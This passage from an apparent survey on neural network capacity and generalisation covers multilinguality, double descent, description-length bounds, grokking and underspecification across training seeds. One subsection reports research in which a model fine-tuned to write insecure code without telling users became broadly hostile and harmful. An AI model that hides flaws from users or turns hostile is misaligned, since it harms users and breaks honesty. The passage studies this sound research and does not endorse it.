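There is also a theoretical reason to think that a lack of capacity doesn't cause every decline. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word or sentence. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a perfect multilingual embedding space, as the paper defines it, needs capacity that grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In practice, the quality of the space still declined, by an amount that depended on the data, the computation and the evaluation method. The proof doesn't cover the weights, which also have to store each language's vocabulary and grammar.

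### Too little data

To separate the effects of limited data from those of limited capacity, Foroutan and colleagues varied the share of English in two ways. In one set of runs, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other 29 languages. Loss on those languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the data. In the other set, they kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English, which could then reach 60% of the data without harming the other languages. The models were the same size in both sets, so the harm in the first came from having less text in those languages.

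In other cases, keeping the amount of data per task fixed isn't enough to identify why performance declines. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examined models that convert informal spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average. With 12 languages, it had fallen by about 40% when total data grew with each language, and by about 52% when total data was fixed. Lack of data can't explain the whole decline, but the paper acknowledges that its experiments don't separate the effect of limited parameters from that of interference between languages.

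Making a model larger doesn't help it learn a skill that none of its training examples require. Suppose one example in a million requires a certain skill. A dataset of 100,000 examples then has about a 90% chance of containing no such example, and repeating the same data doesn't help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore extends the quantisation model so that both the number of parameters and the amount of unique data limit how many skills a model learns. Extra parameters help most when the model has enough unique data to use them.

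### Conflicting gradients

Gradients conflict when a change that improves one task makes another worse. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the best direction to change them is (1, 0) for task A and (−0.8, 0.6) for task B. Adding the two gives (0.2, 0.6), which improves each task only a fifth as much as its own best direction would. Such conflicts can slow training or make it settle on poor weights, even if the network has room for both tasks.

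Researchers can measure the angle between two tasks' gradients. A wide angle shows that the tasks conflict at that point in training, but other weights may still work well for both. Finding weights that let the same network perform both tasks well is stronger evidence, because it proves that capacity wasn't the limit. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' tiny mathematics adapters did better when they imitated a larger one, which suggests that capacity wasn't what had limited them.

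Conflict between tasks is hard to separate from a lack of capacity because a larger network can reduce both. Its weights can change in more directions, so two tasks are less likely to need opposite changes to the same weights. The multilingual studies above mostly compare losses, so it is unclear how much of the penalty comes from conflict.

He, Benhaim and colleagues propose in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* that the loss on a language family depends only on its share of the training data, whatever the other languages are. If so, conflicts between particular families would matter little. Longpre and colleagues found that the other languages do matter. Their formula gives some of those languages separate weights, and it explained 82% of the variation in loss on new mixtures, compared with 70% for He and colleagues' formula.

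### Forgetting earlier tasks

When a model learns tasks one after another, later training can overwrite the weights that earlier tasks need, because nothing in the later data prevents it. This happened with Nguyen and colleagues' random sequences.

Foroutan and colleagues saw a milder form of forgetting when they introduced languages in stages. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on English for the first quarter of training, then on all the languages. Its English loss rose when the other languages were added, then recovered, since English was still in the data and the model could relearn what it had lost. The model later handled both English and the new languages, so the temporary rise wasn't due to a lack of capacity.

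Introducing languages in stages didn't improve the final results for non-English languages. English results improved, mainly because the staged schedules contained more English text.

### Performing several tasks at once

A network can store many tasks but be unable to perform several of them at once. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) represents a network as a set of inputs, a set of outputs and connections between them, where each connection is a task. Two tasks interfere if they share an input or an output, or if another connection links the input of one to the output of the other.

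Suppose a network has three inputs and three outputs. If every input connects to every output, the network can perform nine tasks, but only one at a time. It can't use input 1 for output 1 and input 2 for output 2 at the same time, because input 1 also sends a signal to output 2. If each input connects only to its own output, the network can perform only three tasks, but it can perform them all at once.

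Alon and colleagues prove that this trade-off between the average number of connections and the ability to multitask holds for any network architecture. How severe the trade-off is depends on how the connections are arranged, and networks with random-like, locally sparse connections can multitask relatively well. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) addresses the same problem.

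More precise weights don't remove this limit, because the interference comes from shared connections. The packing formula for small circuits has a similar trade-off, where doubling the number of circuits active at once cuts the number that fit to a quarter. A network can avoid the interference by using the shared parts for one task at a time. If a model succeeds at two tasks separately but fails when doing both at once, it has stored both, so a shortage of storage can't explain the failure.

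## Why a network with room to memorise can still generalise

A model with too little capacity gets worse at some of its tasks, but one with plenty of capacity could store its training examples one by one and learn nothing that helps with new ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can do this.

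Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. One of their networks had about 1.65 million parameters. After training on 50,000 images, it classified all of them correctly, along with 86% of the held-out images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and retrained the same network with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it classified only 9.8% of the held-out images correctly, no better than guessing.

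Storing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, because choosing one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits. That is 0.1 bits per parameter, far below the capacities that researchers have measured with random strings. A larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

The network had the same architecture, training algorithm and number of parameters for true and random labels, so these can't explain on their own why it generalised only with the true labels. Classical learning theory guarantees similar errors on training data and new data if the learner can return only a limited set of functions, but this guarantee doesn't cover a learner that can fit any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that counting only the functions training can reach, rather than all those the architecture can represent, doesn't restore the guarantee, because training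 also reached functions that fit the random labels.

Deliberate restraints don't explain most of the network's ability to generalise either. Developers often penalise large weights (weight decay) or train on altered copies of the images, but using both raised the network's held-out score only from 86% to 89%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, networks still fitted every label, and held-out error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so a network can learn a pattern while memorising exceptions to it.

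### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected error on new data to follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit the noise in the training data. In *double descent*, as the model grows, the error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made this pattern widely known in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989. Double descent also occurs in much simpler models than neural networks.

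A linear example shows how the peak can arise. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but a measurement error has given the only training example a label of 0.1. The model multiplies a single feature by a single weight. The feature is 0.01 in the training example, so the weight has to be 10 to fit the label. On a new input where the feature is 1, the model predicts 10.

If we add a second feature whose value in the training example is 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about (0.001, 0.1), and it predicts about 0.1 on a new input where both features are 1. For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero weights always ends at this smallest solution.

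At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit the data, even if that fit requires extreme weights. Extra parameters give the model more ways to fit the data, which helps if training tends to find a good one.

### Bits available and bits used

A model's file size limits how complicated its function can be, but a large file can also compute a simple function. For example, a 1,000-bit file can hold a 100-bit program followed by 900 unused bits. Those 900 bits can have any values, so 2^900 of the 2^1,000 possible files, a fraction of 2^−100, compute the same function. *From SLT to AIT*, a theoretical post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, uses this argument for programs and then extends it to neural networks.

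Networks have unused bits too. If a ReLU neuron never switches on, its outgoing weights can have any values without changing the network's output. With 1,000 outgoing weights of 16 bits each, that leaves 16,000 bits free.

The general rule uses a *prior*, a distribution for drawing random weights before seeing any data. If a fraction 2^−*k* of the prior's volume computes a function, about *k* bits are enough to specify that function, however long the weight file is. Alice and Bob, who exchanged messages in the counting proof, can do it like this:

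1. They agree on a random number generator and use it to produce the same endless list of weight settings, drawn from the prior.
2. Alice goes through the list until she finds a setting that computes her function. One setting in 2^*k* does, so she can expect to find it around position 2^*k*.
3. She sends Bob the position, which takes about *k* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.
4. Bob looks up the setting at that position and runs the network.

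The argument depends only on the length of the message, so it holds even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. Redundant weights save bits because the more settings compute a function, the sooner one of them appears in the list.

Redundancy favours some functions over others only if they have different amounts of it. Any function that uses 1,000 distinct neurons in a layer saves the same 8,530 bits because the neurons can be reordered, so reordering doesn't change which of these functions takes the fewest bits to specify. Neurons that never switch on do favour some functions, because a function that needs fewer working neurons leaves more weights free to vary.

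### Flat solutions and the learning coefficient

The *minimum description length* principle favours the model that needs the fewest bits in total to describe it and to correct its errors on the training data. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in 1993. If a small change to a weight barely affects the error, a few digits are enough to specify the weight. Solutions whose weights tolerate such changes are called *flat*, and Wilson cites the 1993 work as one reason to expect flat solutions to be more compressible.

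Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the cost of precision exact. It studies Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior over weights and gives more probability to those that predict the data well. Let V(ε) be the fraction of the prior's volume in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, leaving out a slowly changing term,

$$-\log_2 V(\varepsilon) \approx \lambda \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \text{constant}$$

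The number λ is the *learning coefficient*. Each time the tolerance ε halves, specifying good enough weights takes λ more bits.

For a single weight with squared error, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, because the weight has to be only √2 times as precise to halve the error. For two weights that each need a specific value, λ is 1. The two weights in the earlier model only have to add up to 2, so λ is 1/2, the same as for one weight. The learning coefficient can therefore be much lower than the parameter count suggests.

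### From a short description to a low error

A short description also gives a guarantee about new inputs. Suppose a classifier fits *m* training examples perfectly, and K bits describe it in a code that someone chose before seeing the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

$$\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The proof is short:

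1. Take a classifier with an error rate above ε. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
2. At most 2^K classifiers have K-bit descriptions. The probability that any bad one among them fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^K e^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

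Suppose a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and can be described in 10,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new images is at most (6,931 + 3)/50,000, or about 13.9%. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so the same bound holds for a network with a billion parameters if it can be described in 10,000 bits.

The formula also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that memorises 50,000 random labels almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits, which gives an error limit of 230%. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this limit doesn't guarantee any generalisation, which is the right result for random labels.

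If the classifier makes some errors in training, a similar bound still applies. In the form that Wilson gives, the error rate on new inputs exceeds the training error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With the same 10,000 bits and 50,000 images, this is 26 percentage points.

These bounds are useless if the description is the raw weight file. At 32 bits per parameter, the network from the random-label experiment takes up 53 million bits, and the first formula gives an error-rate limit of over 70,000%. Researchers therefore compress the trained network first. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues did this in 2022 and showed, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

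Error is harder to bound for language models because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Wilson says that Lotfi and colleagues in 2024 and Finzi and colleagues in 2025 adapted the bounds to deal with this. Some of the resulting bounds are non-vacuous for models with billions of parameters, and some get tighter as models grow. A non-vacuous bound is only better than a trivial guarantee, so the true error can still be much lower than the bound.

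The calculation is much easier for a small adapter, since the original model can count as part of the code. The 13-parameter adapter for arithmetic problems takes 208 bits and was trained on about 7,500 problems, so the second formula limits the gap to about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the original model had not already seen those problems, which is uncertain for the Qwen models used.

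### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

These bounds explain good generalisation only if training finds functions with short descriptions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this with functions of seven yes/no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 outputs.

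The probability that random weights produced a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity K. A preference for simple functions has to be this strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancelled, so random weights produced simple and complex functions about equally often. Without the preference, almost every function produced would have been complex.

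Mingard and colleagues then tested whether weakening the preference would harm generalisation. They weakened it by drawing larger random initial weights in networks with tanh neurons. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs and tested it on the other 64. The training data fit 2^64 functions, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

When the correct function was simple, networks with a strong preference for simple functions made far fewer errors than networks with a weaker one. Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. Both did poorly when the correct function was very complex. The version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, also attributes the success of deep networks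 to this preference combined with structure in the data.

This is good evidence that the preference causes generalisation, because the researchers changed its strength and measured the result. But the functions are tiny, and nobody can list all the functions that a language model might compute.

Evidence from larger networks is less direct. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until the network fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones, which suggests that much of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture rather than the training algorithm. He also reports that larger language models have a stronger preference for simple sequences, but considers the reason an open question.

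Other models can behave in the same way. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 and penalises higher powers of *x* more heavily. This penalty leads the polynomial to fit simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. He concludes that a flexible model biased towards simple solutions is enough to reproduce the random-label results.

### Criticism of singular learning theory

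Singular learning theory shows that Bayesian learning eventually favours weights with a low learning coefficient. This would help explain generalisation if those weights computed simple functions, but Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that they don't have to. A designer could build a model in which most weight settings compute a complicated function and only a few compute a constant. The theory would apply to this model too, but Bayesian learning would favour the complicated function.

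Skalse's own example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure that this polynomial had the claimed property, but he agreed that one could construct a model that did. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but he agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on real data.

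Murfet still sees progress on the second question. In the theory, the expected error on new data after *n* examples is approximately

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself, and ν is the singular fluctuation, another property of the model. The question is then why all three quantities are low for neural networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepts this and also expects low learning coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks. He objects that the theory assumes this link without proving it. He also points out that its main results concern unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation.

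### Why simplicity is not a full explanation

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects more broadly to any explanation based on simplicity. The length of a function's description depends on the code, and any function has a short description in some code. The paper finds no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with good generalisation.

This is consistent with the error bound, which holds because few functions have short descriptions, whatever those functions are like. If someone numbered 1,024 extremely complicated functions, for example, each would have a 10-bit description. If one of them fitted 50,000 examples perfectly, its guarantee would be as strong as that of a simple function with a 10-bit description.

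The bound therefore doesn't explain why real data have a good solution among the functions that are simple for networks to represent. If every function were equally likely to give the correct answers, no preference among functions would help on average. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers, but doesn't endorse, several explanations, including that the world is simple and that people collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns.

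The preference for simple functions explains how a network can generalise on structured data but also memorise random labels. The network generalises only if this preference matches the structure of the data, and it is still unclear why the two match so often.

### When text no longer fits into the model

Morris and colleagues, who measured capacity with random strings, ran the same kind of experiment on real text, training models on 64-token passages from a large web collection after carefully removing duplicates. To separate memorisation from generalisation, they compared each model with a stronger reference model trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the smaller model predicted it better than the reference did.

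As the dataset grew, total memorisation rose and then fell. Loss on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity, at around 100,000 passages. Just before that point, performance on new text got worse. This is a form of double descent in which the amount of data changes instead of the model's size. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

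Part of the fall in memorisation comes from the method of measurement. With a large dataset, the smaller model predicts most of its training passages less well than the reference, so those passages no longer count towards memorisation. A second test, which gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage to complete, supports the conclusion more directly. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage exactly, while those trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

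### Grokking

Models with room to memorise their training data sometimes generalise anyway, so a shortage of capacity can't be the only reason models generalise. In *grokking*, for example, a model fits its training data early but does poorly on new examples, and then generalises much later in training.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* studied small transformers that learned modular division. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The study used the prime 113 instead of 7, which gives 12,656 problems. The models trained on half of them. Storing those answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the 0.8 bits per parameter measured for these models.

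In the experiments, models with much more capacity than they needed to memorise the answers still generalised immediately. Grokking began only at larger sizes, and its onset depended on how quickly a model could memorise compared with how quickly it could learn the rule.

The study measured memorisation time by training models on random answers. Memorisation took about 3,100 passes through the data when the data filled half of a model's capacity, and about 37 when they filled a tenth. The time needed to learn the rule also fell as models grew, but less steeply. Small models therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the answers, while larger ones memorised the answers first and learned the rule later.

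Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although the latter was typically about a third smaller. The fitted curves also predicted that models of any size would fail to grok consistently for primes above about 168. Grokking still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not consistently at any tested size for 193, 197 or 199. The evidence comes from very small models on arithmetic, and the relationship must be recalibrated for each training setup.

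A model that already fits its training data by memorising it can still learn to generalise if training continues. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this happens because a circuit that computes the underlying rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights than a circuit that memorises them, so weight decay gradually favours the rule. Spare capacity can therefore delay generalisation without preventing it.

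The error bound assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution, and the experiments tested models on held-out data from that distribution. Goodfire derives a bound for Bayesian learners that doesn't need this assumption. However, that bound limits only the total error of a learner that keeps receiving correct answers, and much of the error could occur just after the inputs change. A simple function can score well on held-out data and still rely on a superficial cue that fails elsewhere, as *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns.

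## What training data leave undecided

A held-out test can show that a network generalises on the training distribution, but not which of several rules it uses. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied the consequences in systems ranging from image classifiers to models that predict kidney injury.

Here, *pipeline* means the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model, including the architecture, the training algorithm and the held-out test. If many predictors have nearly the same held-out error, arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the pipeline returns.

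The simplest example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns. β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. Infections grow at a rate of 0.25 per day if β is 0.5 and D is 4, but also if β is 0.3 and D is 20. They later peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair of values and 53% with the second.

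D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the same equations they then fitted, so the model was correct for these data. Even so, starting the fit from a different value of D changed the forecast, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. A medical estimate of D would have shown which fit to use.

### Forced failures and arbitrary ones

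A *stress test* checks a model on inputs chosen to reveal how it works, such as blue squares for a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. Some stress tests compare a model's accuracy across groups of people. Others use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

A model can fail a stress test because its training data are misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the picture doesn't contain, so the classifier with the best held-out score has to use them. It will do badly on patients whom no doctor has examined. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, and every model trained well on the same data should share it.

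In an underspecified failure, a model that follows the intended rule would score as well on held-out data as the one that fails, but the pipeline doesn't reliably produce it. Correcting this kind of failure need not lower the held-out score, though correcting a structural failure usually does.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal and then compare the models on stress tests. They also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If it does, the models may not be equally good.

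A large spread between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a small spread doesn't rule it out, because every run may learn the same rule. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added an artificial pattern to small photographs so that either one was enough to predict the label. A fully connected network always used the pattern, which allowed a flat boundary to separate the classes. Two convolutional networks used only the pattern if it lay in a direction to which their architecture was sensitive. Otherwise they used only the photograph, even though the resulting rule was more complicated and less accurate. The architecture and the form of the data determined which one a network used, so a preference for simple functions doesn't always predict the choice.

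### Two networks with the same error

D'Amour and colleagues show mathematically how extra parameters can lead to different models with the same score. They analyse a network with one hidden layer:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^\top \sigma(Wx)$$

The first-layer weights W are random and fixed, σ is a simple function such as the ReLU, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights θ. A network with N hidden neurons therefore has N adjustable parameters, which it fits to *n* examples. The correct output is a linear function of the input. If N is larger than *n*, many values of θ fit the examples exactly, and training picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. The choice of W serves as the random seed.

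When N, *n* and the number of input dimensions are all large, nearly every choice of W gives the same mean squared error R on the training distribution. Suppose two networks make errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ on the same input. The mean squared difference between their predictions is

$$S = \mathbb{E}[(e_1 - e_2)^2] = 2R - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e_1 e_2]$$

S is zero if the networks make identical errors and 2R if their errors are unrelated. It is small when there are few parameters per example, rises quickly as N/*n* grows, then stays close to 2R over a wide range. Heavily overparameterised networks can therefore have the same score while sharing almost none of their errors.

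These differences matter when the inputs change. D'Amour and colleagues add the same small vector to every test input, in a direction that changes one network's output but not the correct answer. The extra error grows with the square of the vector's length. In their calculations, a short vector roughly tripled the error of the targeted network but hardly affected a network with an independent W.

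Every network of this kind has its own weak direction, which its held-out score doesn't reveal. However, the researchers designed the shift to harm one particular network. Ordinary changes in the data, such as a new camera or a new group of patients, wouldn't target a network's weights, and experiments are needed to find out whether they have similar effects.

### Image classifiers and pronouns

In one such experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

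| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's spread in accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its spread was also about 20 times as large on images with changed contrast as on ordinary ones. Neither model's accuracy on ordinary images reliably predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

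Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of this increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. But the models' accuracy on ObjectNet varied more than random errors would produce, while their accuracy on ordinary images did not.

For language, they used BERT, a model from 2018 that developers fine-tuned for particular tasks. They pre-trained a version with 340 million parameters five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave them 100 models. One task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on it.

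One noun in each stress-test sentence was an occupation. The wording was enough to identify the right noun, but a model could also rely on whether men or women usually do that job. The correlation between the models' preferences and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type. Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost uncorrelated with this reliance, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Models that came from the same pre-training run tended to resemble each other, so some of the differences arose before fine-tuning.

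### One hundred copies of BERT

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found an even wider spread. They fine-tuned a smaller BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

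On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that require some grammar to judge. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that labels the second sentence as implied whenever the two sentences use the same words will get this wrong, although that shortcut often works on the training data.

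Accuracy on these swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4% to 76%. But on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no model got more than 4% right. Comparing seeds would reveal the problem with swapped sentences but not the one with passives, because every model failed on passives.

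*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. Dividing them by how well they handled word order gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by which low-loss region their weights occupy. The two behaviours therefore seem to come from separate solutions, separated by weights with higher loss.

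### Language models trained from different seeds

BERT is now an old model, and few groups can afford to train a large modern one several times. The best public collection of repeated training runs uses models that are small by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

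Individual answers were less stable. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at around 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small often haven't learned the answer, so some of the disagreement may come from guesses rather than different rules.

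Models trained with different random seeds may agree more on ordinary text when they are larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such models' next-token probabilities. The models became more alike early in training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last phase was faster in the larger models and never occurred in the smaller ones. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

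More parameters don't make every score stable. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models*, common benchmark scores varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed. Two measures, including loss on Wikipedia text, were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar contrast across three seeds. Its baseline models' average benchmark score varied by only 0.5 points, but their score on a grammar test varied by 1.6, enough to change whether the method being tested appeared to help or harm grammar.

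Some differences between seeds are only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by fine-tuning two BERT models 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A spread of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that seeds really differ unless the test-set noise has been estimated.

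Speech recognition provides the clearest recent parallel to the BERT experiments. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech, using six seeds and 460 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The best and worst runs differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. With a model about four times as large, the differences were 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The smaller difference on Common Voice may partly be due to the larger model having only three seeds, since fewer runs tend to give a narrower range.

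Other behaviour varies less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like biases in judgement after fine-tuning with three random seeds and found that they varied moderately between seeds, only slightly more than scores on a general knowledge test. Averaging over the seeds gave a stable pattern of biases, which the paper attributes mainly to pre-training.

### A narrow lesson or a broad one

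Fine-tuning data can also fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one. If every example shows an assistant giving harmful medical advice, a model could learn to give bad advice about medicine alone or about everything. A held-out test of more medical questions can't show which lesson the model learned.

Betley, Tan and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This broader effect didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the context had changed what the model learned from it.

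Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two lessons in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). With ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model learned the broad lesson. It learned the narrow one when they added a penalty that kept its answers on other subjects close to those of the original model, so it had enough capacity to represent the narrow lesson.

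The broad solution reached a lower loss and was robust to larger changes in the weights. Flat, economical solutions have these properties and often generalise well on the training distribution, but here the properties favoured a solution that nobody wanted. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds might not have revealed the alternative, because training consistently favoured the broad solution.

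### Counting models that disagree

Changing the seed finds only solutions that training happens to reach. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately search for others. They consider the largest set of models that all have low error on training and held-out data but disagree with each other on almost every input from another distribution. They define the degree of underspecification as this set's share of all the models that an architecture can represent.

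This definition is hard to apply literally. With only two labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so three models can't all disagree with each other almost everywhere. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser requirement and count how many models they can train to meet it.

Their requirement concerns the *input gradient*, which shows how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. They train several models together and penalise any pair whose input gradients **g** and **h** point along the same line:

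$$\cos^2(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2}{(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g})(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h})}$$

For example, in the earlier model whose two weights only had to add up to 2, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit. Since the model is linear, its weights are its input gradient. The penalty for this pair is 0 because each model gives zero weight to the input that the other uses. The penalty for (2, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.5 because both use the first input. A third model's gradient couldn't be at right angles to both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the count is two, one for each rule.

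Image classifiers need a further restriction, because two of them could respond to different patterns of isolated pixels that never occur in photographs and still give the same answer on every real picture. Teney and colleagues therefore also penalise sensitivity to changes that don't look like natural variation. To learn what natural variation looks like, they need unlabelled images, preferably including the kinds the model will be used on later.

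Three models trained on one set of questions about pictures gave the same answers on most training and held-out examples but relied on different parts of the image. This is direct evidence that the data permit several rules. The number of models found depends on the architecture, the strength of the penalties and the success of training. Finding only one model could mean that the data permit only one rule, or that the search missed the others.

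### What each remedy can settle

If developers add training data to rule out a shortcut, the new examples have to be ones where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, as blue squares do when the rules are colour and shape. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggest training sets that cover more grammatical constructions. A few such examples may not be enough, because a network with spare capacity can memorise them as exceptions. Developers also have to know which rules to distinguish, and examples that rule out one unintended rule can still fit others.

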